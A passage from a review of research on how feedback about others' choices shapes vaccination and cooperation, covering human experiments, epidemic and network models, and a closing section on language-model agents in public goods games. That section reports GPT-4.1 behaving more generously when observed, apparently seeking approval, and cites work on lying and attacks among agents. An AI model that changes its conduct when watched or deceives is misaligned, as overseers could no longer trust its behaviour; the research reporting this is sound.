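Lazić's experiments in Serbia used an invented disease, Hebdo fever, so that participants couldn't have any experience of it. In the first experiment, 174 people rated their willingness to get vaccinated from 1 to 101, first without knowing the vaccination rate, then after reading that it was 10% and that it was 90%, in random order. Their average willingness was 72 without a rate, 70 with the low rate and 79 with the high one. The drop from 72 to 70 wasn't statistically significant.

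Having the same people answer three times makes small differences easier to detect, but it also makes the experiment's purpose easy to guess. Participants who thought the researchers wanted them to respond to the norm may have done so for that reason. Participants overall were also very favourable to vaccination, with an average attitude of 91 out of 101.

In a second experiment, 217 younger adults were told that the vaccination rate was either 20% or 80%, and then gave reasons for their choice. Those who chose the vaccine mostly wanted to protect themselves and others, whichever rate they were told. Those who refused it rarely agreed that they were relying on others' vaccinations.

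This is evidence against widespread, deliberate free-riding, but people may not want to admit to free-riding or may not think of their choice that way. Refusers more often said that they had weighed the risks themselves or believed the vaccine was unnecessary. Someone who considers a vaccine unnecessary because hardly anyone around them gets ill is benefiting from others' vaccinations, even if they don't realise it.

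Campaigns can't always advertise a high vaccination rate. In Lazić's third experiment, participants read that 60% of the country had been vaccinated, and adding a message about protecting oneself worked better than adding one about protecting others or stopping the disease. Similarly, Senderey, Ohana and colleagues (2022) report that messages about personal medical benefits are more effective than messages based on norms and peer pressure. Knowing who else has had a vaccine may not matter to people who aren't yet convinced that they need it.

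### Does a closer group have more influence?

The message of Galizzi and colleagues was about friends and acquaintances, while that of Moehring and colleagues was about a whole country. On the same 100-point scale, the first raised intentions by about 10 points at high coverage and the second by about 1. This difference could have many causes, because Galizzi and colleagues asked people to imagine a rate for a familiar vaccine, while Moehring and colleagues gave them a true rate for a new vaccine in the middle of a pandemic. The comparison therefore doesn't show that local norms are ten times as powerful.

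Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius (2008) tested this more directly in a hotel, using messages stating that 75% of guests had reused their towels. Guests reused towels more often when the message referred to people who had stayed in the same room than when it referred to the hotel's guests in general. Previous occupants of a room are no better guide to sensible towel use than anyone else in the hotel, so closeness itself seemed to matter.

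The result has not replicated well. Later experiments in two German hotels tested the same kinds of message and found that both the norm messages and an ordinary environmental appeal increased reuse compared with no message. But the norm messages did no better than the appeal, and references to the same room had no consistent advantage.

Researchers disagree about whether norm messages affect towel use at all. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Tahira Jamil and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2016) combined seven studies, most of which had individually found no significant effect. They calculated that the data were about 37 times as likely if the messages worked as if they didn't. Carlsson and colleagues (2017) object that pooling the studies this way can show an effect that doesn't exist.

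For example, suppose 80% of guests reuse towels in one hotel and 40% in another, whatever the message. If two-thirds of the norm messages but only one-third of the ordinary ones are in the first hotel, the pooled reuse rates are 67% for norm messages and 53% for ordinary ones. Comparing messages only within each hotel avoids this mistake. Carlsson and colleagues used a model that also allows the effect to vary between studies and found "at best weak evidence" for norm messages, according to Replication Index's *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016).

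If it's hard to tell whether norm messages work, it must be even harder to tell whether a closer group makes them work better. Reliably detecting a difference between reuse rates of 45% and 50% takes about 1,560 guests per message. The German experiments had samples of 724 and 204. Pacific Standard's *How Can Hotels Get People to Reuse Dirty Towels?* describes an experiment at two alpine resorts that had 132 guests for three messages. A closer group could have a real but modest advantage that these experiments would probably miss.

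People seem to care which group a message mentions. In *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a standard deviation more willing to use a health chatbot after messages about peers or family than after messages about experts. But peers and experts differ in more ways than how close they are to the participant, so this doesn't show that a friend's example influences people more than a stranger's.

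*Limits of the effect of social information on the voluntary provision of public goods* (2013) found in field experiments that information about others' contributions stopped influencing people once the reported contributions became too extreme. Players in the study by Irlenbusch and colleagues also seemed to discount the highest contribution in their group when they knew it was the highest. A fundraiser would probably do better to mention a generous gift that readers can imagine making than an enormous one.

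For vaccination, the often large difference between local and national figures may matter more. Suppose 70% of a country is vaccinated but only 30% of one town. The national figure gives people in the town a stronger descriptive norm, so Moehring and colleagues suggest emphasising national norms in such places. But the local figure is usually a better guide to the risk of infection, and it gives a self-interested resident more reason to get vaccinated. Which figure encourages more vaccination there depends on whether residents care more about the norm or the risk.

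### What carries over to repeated games?

Message experiments probably understate free-riding, because stating an intention has no consequences and readers have to work out for themselves what a vaccination rate means for their risk. In Ibuka and colleagues' game, by contrast, players were given a table of infection risks and lost points if they fell ill. Games, however, may understate the influence of norms, because what a few strangers do with their points is weak evidence of how people like the player normally behave.

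Norms should also matter less as a game goes on. Moehring and colleagues found the largest effects among undecided people, and expect such messages to become less effective as people make their own decisions and see what their friends do. Players in a repeated game decide again every round, so a norm would be most likely to influence them in the first round or two.

Another difference is that players' responses in a repeated game change what everyone sees next, whereas a message experiment measures only the first response. Suppose a campaign directly persuades an extra 10% of a group to vaccinate in every round. In Galizzi and colleagues' unadjusted data, ratings rose by about 0.17 points for each extra point of coverage between 10% and 75%. If players responded to the previous round's rate in that way, coverage would rise by another 1.7 points in the second round and 0.3 in the third, for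 a total gain of about 12 points. If they free-rode as much as Ibuka and colleagues' players, who were 19 points less likely to vaccinate after full coverage than after none, the total gain would be about 8 points.

Linear public goods games have no such free-riding response to counteract the norm, which may be one reason conditional cooperation is much easier to find in them than bandwagoning is in vaccination games.

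Players can also show what they approve of, for example by refusing to help a free-rider, whereas survey participants can only read about what others approve of. *Minimal effects from injunctive norm and contentiousness treatments on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* (Carey, Keirns and colleagues, 2022) found that accurate figures on public support for Covid-19 vaccination hardly changed people's vaccination intentions in Great Britain, Canada and New Hampshire. But in a "transmission game" by Woike and colleagues, messages about injunctive norms substantially reduced risk-taking, while information about what others did was ineffective or even counterproductive.

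## What do models predict for local and global information?

Hardly any experiment has changed whose infections or choices people learn about while leaving their contacts the same, but modellers can do this easily. In one vaccination model, people who know how many of their own contacts are infected have a much smaller outbreak than people who know only the figure for the whole population, with about the same number of vaccinations. In a model of cooperation, comparing oneself with strangers instead of neighbours usually helps free-riders take over. Both results depend on the rules the simulated people use to make decisions, and small changes to those rules can reverse conclusions like these.

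### Who gets the warning in time?

*Epidemic prevalence information on social networks can mediate emergent collective outcomes* (Sharma, Menon and colleagues, 2019) simulates vaccination during an outbreak on the real social network of a village in southern India, where 1,180 people had about ten contacts each. The disease passes only between contacts. At the start, 0.5% of people are infected and nobody is vaccinated. Anyone still susceptible can get vaccinated at any time, and the vaccine works immediately.

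People judge the danger from the level of infection they know about,

$$f_i = \alpha\,\frac{I}{N} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{k_i}{k},$$

where $I$ of the $N$ people in the village are infected, as are $k_i$ of the person's $k$ contacts. If $\alpha$ is 0, people know only about their contacts (local information). If $\alpha$ is 1, they know only the figure for the whole village (global information).

To decide, each person plays a game against an imaginary opponent who has the same contacts and the same information. This is a way of asking whether vaccinating would still be worthwhile if someone in the same position did it too. Suppose one of a person's ten contacts is infected, none is immune, and information is local. Sharma and colleagues' numbers then give these payoffs:

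| | Opponent vaccinates | Opponent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Don't vaccinate | 0.30 | 0.002 |

Each of the two wants to do the opposite of the other, so the equilibrium is for both to vaccinate with the same probability, chosen so that neither option is better. Here that probability is 49%. In general it is

$$p = \frac{0.5f_i - 0.45f_p - 0.002}{0.098},$$

where $f_p$ is the share of contacts who are immune. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

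With global information, the same person would learn that 0.5% of the village is infected and would vaccinate with a probability of only about 0.5%. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the probability would be 25%.

In a rough calculation, six infected people with ten contacts each put about 60 others directly at risk. If everyone makes one decision, local information leads about 29 people to vaccinate, all of them contacts of an infected person. Global information leads about six people to vaccinate, but they are scattered across the village, and most likely none of them has an infected contact.

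Immune contacts make the difference larger. The following figures also come from the formula:

| Immune contacts out of ten | Chance of vaccinating with one infected contact (local) | Chance with two infected contacts (local) | Share of the village that must be infected before the person considers vaccinating (global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 3% | 54% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 18.4% |

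Under global information, someone with a single immune contact doesn't vaccinate until nearly a tenth of the village is infected at the same time. People with no immune contacts vaccinate first, and many of them are in parts of the network that the disease hasn't reached.

In one simulated outbreak, 17% of the village caught the disease under local information and 42% under global information. Vaccination rates were similar, at 22% and 19%, but vaccination began almost immediately under local information. Under global information, it began only after two average infectious periods, when the disease was already widespread.

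Infections were also higher under global information at every value of $R_0$ that Sharma and colleagues tried, with 1,000 simulated outbreaks for each. Local information led to more vaccination when $R_0$ was low or high, but global information led to more when $R_0$ was in between. Even at these intermediate values, more people caught the disease under global information because much of the vaccination came too late. An experimenter who only counted vaccinations could therefore miss the main effect of the feedback or get its direction wrong.

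The result on infections doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. Sharma and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of payoff values and kept the 127 that satisfied their assumptions about which outcomes people prefer. Global information still led to more infections, and it also did so on random networks. But these checks all use the same decision rule, so they can't show what would happen if people decided differently.

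Local information also made the outcome less predictable when $R_0$ was close to 1. Total vaccination clustered around two levels, rather than one as under global information. A health agency that relied on local warnings might therefore see very different vaccination rates in two similar towns.

The advantage of local information depends on how quickly people learn of an infection and become protected. The simulated villagers know immediately when a contact is infected, and the vaccine protects them before the contact can infect them. In the smartphone game of Girardini and colleagues, reports covered the previous day and infections lasted only about a day, so many infectious contacts would have recovered before a warned player was protected. The game was therefore very unlikely to show the benefit the model predicts.

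The model also varies only whether people get local or global news about infections. In both cases, they know exactly how many of their own contacts are immune, so the model doesn't predict the effect of making news about others' vaccinations local or global.

### Comparing oneself with a stranger

In *Shall we turn off the media?*, Aydin, Biondo and colleagues (2019) asked a similar question about cooperation. In their model, 30 players form a ring, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with both neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost to help each neighbour, and a defector pays nothing. After each interaction, one randomly chosen player reconsiders their strategy. With probability $p$, they look at a random member of the whole ring, and otherwise at both neighbours. They then tend to adopt whichever strategy earned more. As $p$ rises, players get more of their information from the whole ring,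 but they still play only with their neighbours.

The measure of success was the fixation probability, the chance that a single cooperator in a ring of defectors eventually converts everyone. When players responded strongly to differences in earnings, this probability quickly fell towards zero as information became more global. At the strongest response tested, cooperation almost never took over once $p$ exceeded 0.4.

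To see why, suppose that helping a neighbour costs 1 and gives the neighbour 5, and that a long row of cooperators is next to a long row of defectors. Cooperators inside their row earn 8, and the one at the edge earns 3. The defector beside that cooperator earns 5, and the other defectors earn nothing.

With local information, the defector at the edge sees a cooperator who earned 3 and a defector who earned nothing, while the cooperator at the edge sees a cooperator who earned 8 and a defector who earned 5. Cooperating looks better to both, so the row of cooperators tends to grow.

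Global information has two opposing effects. A defector far from the edge, who earns nothing, may see a cooperator earning 8 and decide to cooperate. But this new cooperator is surrounded by defectors and earns −2, while its two neighbours exploit it and earn 5 each. Global comparisons therefore spread cooperation to places where it can't survive. Aydin and colleagues suggest that this exploitation usually outweighs the initial gain in cooperation.

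However, the prediction for local information depends on players looking at both neighbours. If they instead looked at one random neighbour, the cooperator at the edge of the row would sometimes compare a payoff of 3 with the next defector's 5. At the strongest setting, that cooperator would switch with a probability of 88%, while the defector making the same comparison would switch with a probability of 12%. The row of cooperators would shrink, leaving little cooperation even without global information. Aydin and colleagues describe the one-neighbour version in their introduction and the two-neighbour version in their methods section, so it's not certain which they simulated. They wrote the paper in 72 hours for a workshop and apologise for inaccuracies.

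Players with local information compare themselves with both neighbours, while those with global information see only one person. So $p$ changes the number of people a player sees as well as whether the information is local or global. A cleaner test would keep this number the same.

When players hardly responded to earnings, the fixation probability of cooperation rose with $p$, peaked at about 0.3 and then fell. The same pattern appeared when earnings had no influence on players at all, so it can't come from any advantage of cooperating. The peak therefore probably doesn't reflect a benefit from a small amount of global information.

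A related problem is that Aydin and colleagues compare their results with 1/30, or 3.3%, the chance that a lone player's strategy takes over if it has no advantage. Under the rule in their methods section, rare strategies have an advantage even when earnings don't matter. Cooperation can disappear only if the lone cooperator is the player who reconsiders, but it can spread if either of two neighbours reconsiders. With purely local information, this raises the chance of taking over to $2/(30+2)$, or 6.3%, for a lone cooperator and a lone defector alike. A result above 3.3% is therefore not evidence that the ring favours cooperation.

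The ratio of a lone cooperator's chance of taking over to a lone defector's is more informative. When players responded moderately to earnings, this ratio fell as information became more global. When they responded very weakly, it fluctuated but never rose above its value under local information. Much of this variation could be noise, because if each strategy takes over in 6% of 1,000 simulations, the ratio has a standard error of almost 20%.

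The ring model supports the claim that global comparisons harm cooperation, but mainly when people pay close attention to earnings. It also covers only one very simple network. Aydin and colleagues note that looking at neighbours' neighbours instead of random strangers might help cooperation, but they didn't test this.

### Copying between flu seasons

Many vaccination models also assume that people copy whoever did better, but only after each season ends. *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks* contrasts this with payoff maximisation, in which people vaccinate whenever that gives them the higher expected payoff. The population should settle at the Nash equilibrium if everyone maximises, but it may settle somewhere else if people imitate.

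Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), in *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs*, use the most common copying rule, called the Fermi rule. At the end of a season, person $i$ picks one other person $j$ at random and adopts that person's choice with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-K(\pi_j - \pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are what the two people earned and $K$ measures how strongly people respond to the difference. The ring model uses a version of the same rule. If $K$ is 0, people copy half the time whatever the other person earned, and if $K$ is very large, they always copy someone who did better and never someone who did worse.

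Suppose infection costs 1, vaccination costs 0.1 and the vaccine works perfectly. The rule then gives these probabilities of switching:

| Person deciding | Person observed | $K = 1$ | $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, caught the disease | Vaccinated | 71% | almost 100% |
| Unvaccinated, stayed healthy | Vaccinated | 47.5% | 27% |
| Vaccinated | Unvaccinated, stayed healthy | 52.5% | 73% |
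| Vaccinated | Unvaccinated, caught the disease | 29% | almost 0% |

People respond to another person's outcome rather than the risk that person took. Fu, Zhuo and Chen point out that someone may therefore copy a free-rider who was lucky, even in a season when most unvaccinated people fell ill.

This luck can strongly affect vaccination. With $K$ at 1, meetings with infected people push the population towards vaccination with a strength of 0.42 (71% minus 29%), and meetings with healthy free-riders push it away with a strength of 0.05 (52.5% minus 47.5%). In an evenly mixed population, the two effects balance when about 10.6% of unvaccinated people are infected, which is close to the 10% at which a self-interested person would be indifferent. With $K$ at 10, the strengths are about 1 and 0.46, and the effects balance only when 32% of unvaccinated people are infected.

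For a seasonal disease with an $R_0$ of 3, vaccination coverage would settle at 65% if people respond weakly to others' earnings and at 60% if they respond strongly. That drop would raise the share of the whole population that catches the disease from under 4% to almost 13%. Responding strongly makes people worse off here because each person sees only one other person's result, which depends partly on luck.

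If people instead compared the average earnings of all vaccinated people with those of all unvaccinated people, luck would cancel out, and coverage would settle at 65% for any positive value of $K$. In this model, if people respond strongly to earnings, global averages would lead to more vaccination and fewer infections than one acquaintance's experience. Local information was better in the village model because it warned people during the outbreak. Here people choose between seasons, when there is no outbreak to warn them about, so a larger sample is more useful.

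The advantage of averages comes from the number of people observed, not from how near they are. In an evenly mixed population, observing one stranger is no better than observing one neighbour. A model that only replaced neighbours with the same number of strangers would therefore not show this advantage. Replacing one neighbour with a national average would change both the number of people observed and the scope, which would confound their effects.

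### What changes when the vaccine is imperfect?

Fu, Zhuo and Chen also study vaccines that give only partial protection, and these can reverse the usual logic of free-riding. Take a vaccine that cuts transmission to vaccinated people by 40% and a disease with an $R_0$ of 2.5, as in one of their simulations. Their equations give the following risks of infection for one person:

| What everyone else does | Risk without the vaccine | Risk with the vaccine | Reduction |
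|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody vaccinates | 89% | 74% | 15 points |
| Everybody vaccinates | 77% | 58% | 18 points |

The vaccine is slightly more useful when everyone else has it. If nobody vaccinates, the disease is so common that even vaccinated people usually catch it. So if getting vaccinated is as undesirable as a 17-point higher risk of infection, a self-interested person should vaccinate when everybody else does but not when nobody does. News of high coverage would then encourage vaccination even without a social norm.

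As a result, the same population can settle at either high or zero coverage, depending on its history. In the simulations, coverage collapsed once the cost of vaccination passed a certain level and recovered only when the cost fell well below it, a pattern called hysteresis. Fu, Zhuo and Chen suggest that something similar may explain why uptake of the whooping cough vaccine in England and Wales took 14 years to recover, from 30% in 1978 to 91% in 1992.

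They found that coverage was even more fragile on a square grid, where each person has four neighbours. Small changes in cost moved the population between nearly universal vaccination and none, partly because people who copy their neighbours form clusters of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, as the review *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) also describes. When the researchers made 2% of people permanently sceptical, coverage collapsed at less than half the previous cost, because refusal spread from the sceptics to their neighbours.

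On the grid, people can catch the disease only from neighbours and can copy only neighbours, so both infection and information become local. The grid simulations also used a more effective vaccine and lower vaccination costs than those for the evenly mixed population. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that local information makes vaccination fragile. Isolating the effect of information would require keeping the disease on the grid and letting people copy someone from anywhere on it, as Aydin and colleagues did for cooperation.

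*Evolutionary vaccination dynamics under higher-order reinforcement pressure* (2026) adds reinforcement from groups to the copying rule. On a grid, vaccination rose at first as the reinforcement pressure increased, but it peaked when the pressure was still very weak and then gradually declined.

### What if nobody copies anyone?

Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, leave out copying and calculate the vaccination coverage at which nobody gains by changing their choice. The disease spreads locally, through real contact networks, but people know only the average risk for an unvaccinated person, which is in effect global information.

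The results depend on how unevenly contacts are distributed. In a Malawian village with 86 people, equilibrium coverage was higher than in an evenly mixed population when the vaccine cost less than about 39% of the cost of an infection, and lower when it cost more. In two networks of primary school pupils, whose numbers of contacts varied less, coverage was almost the same as with even mixing. In a Facebook network with very uneven connections, coverage fell below the evenly mixed level once the relative cost reached about 30%. So the shape of the network can raise or lower vaccination even if people don't imitate each other.

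Tjikundi and Broom leave the case where people know their own risk for later work, but one of the artificial networks they analyse suggests what would change. In this network, 5 people are each linked to the same 20 others, and there are no other links. With one of their settings for the disease, if half of each group vaccinates, the average risk of infection without the vaccine is 33%, but it is 49% for the 5 well-connected people and 29% for the other 20. If the vaccine costs a third as much as an infection, people who know only the average risk are roughly indifferent to vaccinating. If they knew their own risk, the well-connected people would do better to vaccinate and the others would do better not to.

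This would be much more efficient, because every link involves one of the 5 well-connected people. If just those 5 vaccinate, the disease can't spread, and coverage is 20% instead of 50%. Local information could thus reduce both vaccination and infection. One of the 5 might then be tempted to stop vaccinating, so this outcome may not be stable.

Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *A simulation analysis to characterize the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour*, cite earlier work showing that voluntary vaccination on a contact network can sometimes eliminate a disease even when a model of an evenly mixed population predicts that free-riding makes this impossible. In their own simulations, as in those of Sharma and colleagues, people decide again every day whether to vaccinate as their perceived risk changes.

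### Do people follow these rules?

The village model requires people to respond strongly when someone they know falls ill. The best field evidence comes from *Dueling biological and social contagions* (Fu, Christakis and Fowler, 2017), which followed 744 Harvard students and their friendships during the 2009 flu epidemic. By the end of December, 309 had been vaccinated and 57 had been diagnosed with flu.

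On a given day, 0.78% of unvaccinated students with a friend who had caught the flu got vaccinated, compared with 0.65% of those without such a friend. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the first figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.20% to 2.42%, so having a friend with flu could have made students much less or much more likely to get vaccinated. In the village model, one infected contact out of ten can raise the chance of vaccinating from zero to 49% in a single decision.

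Students with a vaccinated friend had a daily rate of 0.86%, compared with 0.53% for those without one. This looks more like copying than free-riding, though these intervals also overlap. Friends often have similar attitudes and may hear about the same vaccination clinic, so influence may not explain the difference.

Fu, Christakis and Fowler then fitted a model with both kinds of influence to the daily totals of infections and vaccinations. The fitted model gave more weight to friends' flu than to friends' vaccinations. But its main version assumes everyone mixes evenly, so it can't distinguish responses to friends from responses to news about the whole campus. As several network models predict, students with more friends were more likely to vaccinate, with odds about 19% higher for each additional friend.

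The vaccination games add little here because Ibuka and colleagues gave feedback only about the whole group, and Girardini and colleagues' estimates for infections were too imprecise. No human experiment described so far tests whether local news of infections makes people vaccinate earlier or leads to smaller outbreaks.

The copying rules have a different problem, which is that people playing on fixed networks seem to pay little attention to what their neighbours earn. Players in public goods games often learn from their own earnings instead. The players in Girardini and colleagues' study also responded strongly to catching the disease. The Fermi rule can't explain this response, because under that rule people change their choice only if they meet someone who chose differently.

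An experiment on the ring could test whether real people's behaviour depends on whose results they see, though nobody seems to have run it yet. Everyone would play with their neighbours, but some players would see their neighbours' results and others would see those of randomly chosen strangers. If people learn only from their own earnings, the two groups should behave alike.

Models that include awareness have a similar gap between information and behaviour. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, found that modellers often assume people protect themselves in proportion to their awareness or concern, but rarely test this. In survey data from nine Italian regions during the Covid-19 pandemic, awareness, beliefs and trust explained mask-wearing poorly. If the same is true of vaccination, a local warning could worry people more without leading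 them to get vaccinated.

The quarantine game planned by McCool and colleagues comes closest to testing the village model, because players can protect themselves immediately and decide again every day. The researchers will record infections in each group and estimate how many infected contacts it takes before someone quarantines, so they can check whether people with local information act earlier, as the model predicts. Outbreak size will be harder to compare because infections within a cluster of friends depend on one another. Even a game with several hundred players may provide only a few independent outbreaks.

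## Do AI agents respond to feedback about others as people do?

Modellers have to decide in advance how their simulated people will react to what they see. With a language model, experimenters can instead explain the game and let the model choose. In these experiments, the model, called an AI agent, receives the rules and earlier results as text each round and replies with a decision. Running hundreds of groups costs little, so researchers can keep the game the same and change only whose choices each agent sees.

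The agents respond to what others do, but not consistently. Seeing individual contributions lowered cooperation in one experiment and stopped it from declining in another, which used different models. Even agents that cooperate about as much as people on average react to their neighbours differently than people do.

### Adding links to a group summary

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports the most thorough test. Ten copies of qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, played six games for 20 rounds each. After every round, all agents saw an anonymous summary of the group's result, such as the total in the public pool. The experimenters also added up to 90 observation links at random. Each link showed one agent what another had done in earlier rounds, but not what it had earned. With 90 links, every agent saw the past actions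 of the other nine.

The experimenters ran each condition 12 times, for 1,080 games in total, including some that tested the effects of network shape and feedback timing. The table shows the group's total earnings, with later rounds counting slightly less. In the guessing game, the score is the distance from the target, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Game | 0 links | 25 links | 70 links | 90 links | Rank correlation with links |
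|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: try an unknown option or take a safe one | 1,823 | 1,976 | 2,014 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Guessing: choose numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −7,545 | −6,239 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt: earn more if all ten join in | 2,082 | 1,857 | 2,411 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 8,735 | 6,204 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,628 | 3,482 | 3,572 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
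| Bar: go out only if few others do | 192 | 196 | 154 | 125 | −0.54 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except the one for the stag hunt. In the first three games, the choice that appeals to each agent also tends to help the group, and more links helped or did no clear harm. In the other three, individual and group interests conflict, and more links did harm.

The public goods game had a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.5 and gave each agent 20 tokens per round. Groups earned 41% less with all 90 links than with none. Each token given adds 4 tokens to the group's earnings, so average giving can be calculated from the totals. Agents gave about 66% of their tokens with no links, 60% with 25 links, 35% with 70 and 29% with 90. The effect was consistent between runs. When each of the 12 groups without links is compared with each of the 12 fully linked groups, the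 group without links earned more in over nine out of ten pairs.

But agents with no links still had global aggregate feedback, so links only added information about how much particular agents gave. With 25 links, an agent also saw what two or three others gave. No agent had local feedback alone, so the experiment can't show whether local feedback is better than global feedback. It's closer to Croson's experiment, which compared showing people a total with showing them a list of contributions and found little difference in how much they gave on average.

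The bar game is more like a vaccination game. An agent that went to the bar scored 10 if at most six of the ten agents went and −2 if more did, while an agent that stayed at home always scored 1. The agents played badly in every condition. The group would have scored 821 if exactly six agents had gone every round. It would have scored 128 if everyone had stayed at home, which is slightly more than the agents scored with 90 links.

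One reason may be that the agents overreacted to the last round. Ilami and Heydari's estimates imply that an agent was about 56 percentage points less likely to go to the bar if all the others had just gone than if none had. The equivalent figure for people in Ibuka and colleagues' vaccination game was 19 points. A group that reacts as strongly as the agents did will tend to swing between a crowded bar and an empty one.

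The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only six games. With three games on each side, the smallest possible p-value for the difference is 0.05, which is what the experimenters got. They also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs so that information could make a difference, and in the bar game they told agents that going was usually the better choice.

The rule is also hard to apply in advance. Ilami and Heydari advise asking what behaviour greater visibility will amplify, but they acknowledge that observation could have spread generosity in the public goods game as easily as free-riding. An operator may therefore have to run the group to find out which behaviour spreads.

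### Does copying explain the drop?

Ilami and Heydari's explanation is that seeing others makes agents' choices more alike, so whatever most of them are doing spreads. They describe this with a simple equation. If $a_i$ is what agent $i$ did in the last round and $\bar a_i$ is the average of what it saw others do, its next action is

$$a_i' = \eta\,\theta + (1-\eta-\kappa)\,a_i + \kappa\,\bar a_i.$$

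Here $\theta$ is the action that the group summary pulls everyone towards, $\eta$ is the strength of that pull, and $\kappa$ is the strength of copying.

There is good evidence that the agents copied those they could see. In the public goods game, an agent gave about 3.8 tokens more when the agents it could see had given 10 tokens more on average in the previous round, but it hardly responded to the contributions of agents it couldn't see. This comparison is convincing because agents in the same group shared the same history and differed mainly in whom they could see.

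However, copying alone can't explain why contributions fell. Suppose agents have been giving 10 tokens on average, $\theta$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1. The equation predicts an average of 9 in the next round, both without links and with all 90. This holds for any value of $\kappa$, because low contributors move up towards the average as much as high contributors move down.

A larger drop requires copying that is biased downwards. For example, if $\kappa$ is 0.4 and agents aim for only 80% of what they see, the average falls to 8.2 instead of 9. Fischbacher and Gächter found this imperfect conditional cooperation in people, and it's a plausible explanation here too. Ilami and Heydari call their equation a caricature and say that the agents mainly imitated one another downwards. They recorded every decision, so they could test this by checking whether agents responded more to low contributions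 than to high ones.

Another possible explanation is that links make the prompt longer. A fully linked agent reads nine extra lines of numbers, which might change its behaviour even if the numbers had nothing to do with contributions. A condition with nine lines of irrelevant numbers would help rule this out.

### Two clusters and a bridge

Ilami and Heydari also kept the number of links at 40 and changed how they were arranged. The results for the three games with conflicting interests were:

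| Network | Public goods | Public goods with a threshold | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub: a few agents have many links | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Regular: everyone has four links | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Expander: well mixed | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Barbell: two clusters joined by a bridge | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

The barbell network scored lowest in all three games, 13% to 33% below the hub. In the public goods game, agents gave about 35% of their tokens on the barbell and 61% on the hub. In the other two games, the barbell's score was so close to the regular network's that the difference could be due to chance. The network arrangement made no significant difference in the guessing game or the stag hunt, and a difference of less than 2% in the discovery game.

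Agents gave 60% on the regular network but only 35% on the barbell, even though they saw about four others in both cases. The networks differed in whether those others also saw one another. Ilami and Heydari prefer the explanation that free-riding takes hold within each cluster, and the narrow bridge lets in too little outside information to correct it. But every agent also saw the pool's total, so the bridge wasn't its only source of information about the other cluster.

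They write that this reverses the intuition that clusters protect cooperation. But that intuition comes mainly from evolutionary models. In Suri and Watts's experiment with people, tight groups did no better or worse than other networks.

### Other models, other effects

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made almost the same comparison as the one between 0 and 90 links, but got the opposite result. Their groups also had ten agents, which ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. After each of ten rounds, agents in the anonymous condition saw only the average contribution, while those in the public condition saw what each agent had given. The MPCR was 0.3, and agents carried their earnings over between rounds and chose what share to contribute.

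The share contributed fell by about 3 percentage points per round in the anonymous condition but stayed level in the public one, a gap of about 28 points over ten rounds. Adding one programmed agent that always gave everything had almost the same effect as making contributions public.

These figures are less general than they look. Hu and colleagues' regression lets the effect of visibility vary with every other condition, so the headline estimate probably describes only DeepSeek-V3 in groups without programmed givers. Each combination of conditions had only three games. The models were also set to always give their most likely answer, so ten copies that read similar prompts may behave almost identically.

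GPT-4.1 was the model most affected by whether others could see its contributions. When contributions were public and two of the ten agents always gave everything, it gave more than it predicted the others would give. After the ten rounds, all agents played a single game with nine strangers. GPT-4.1 gave very little in that game unless it had previously been in this condition. Signalling can't explain why it gave more then, because there were no later rounds. Hu and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to seek approval.

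The two experiments differ in their models, instructions and payoffs, so we can't tell which of these reversed the effect. The choice of model alone could easily have reversed it. In a game described in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), all agents saw everyone's contributions, without names, and could join an institution that allowed rewards and punishments. Average contributions varied by model, from 5.4 of 20 tokens for o1-mini to 18.7 for Llama-3.3-70B.

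Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, measured the effect of disclosure more cleanly by stopping the game and asking for one decision with and without the record of earlier rounds. They compared seven families of small open models at two stages of training, first after learning only from examples of good answers and then after also learning from preferences or rewards.

When the instructions said the game would probably continue, showing the record lowered the contribution rate by 16 points at the earlier stage and 22 points at the later one. When the instructions said this was the final round, the estimated drops were 16 and 12 points, but the effect varied so much between model families that these drops could be due to chance.

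What the records showed may explain much of this. The records came from earlier games between the models, in which probably fewer than half of the agents contributed. Models that saw a record contributed about 42% of the time if the game was to continue, so they may have matched the behavior they read about. A record of a more generous group might have raised contributions.

The same team also had copies of each model play one another for 200 rounds while seeing either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. Averaged over six games, the longer record lowered cooperation by 8 points at the earlier stage of training and 11 at the later one, but by only 1 point before either stage. Much of the sensitivity to feedback therefore seems to come from how companies train models to be helpful. People have had no equivalent training, which is a reason to expect them to respond differently.

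Feedback about neighbours can also change how agents play without changing how well they do on average. In the survival game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), letting agents see their neighbours' resources almost tripled the number of attacks and roughly doubled the share of games that ended in coexistence, but the average survival rate stayed at 55%.

### Do stronger models agree with one another?

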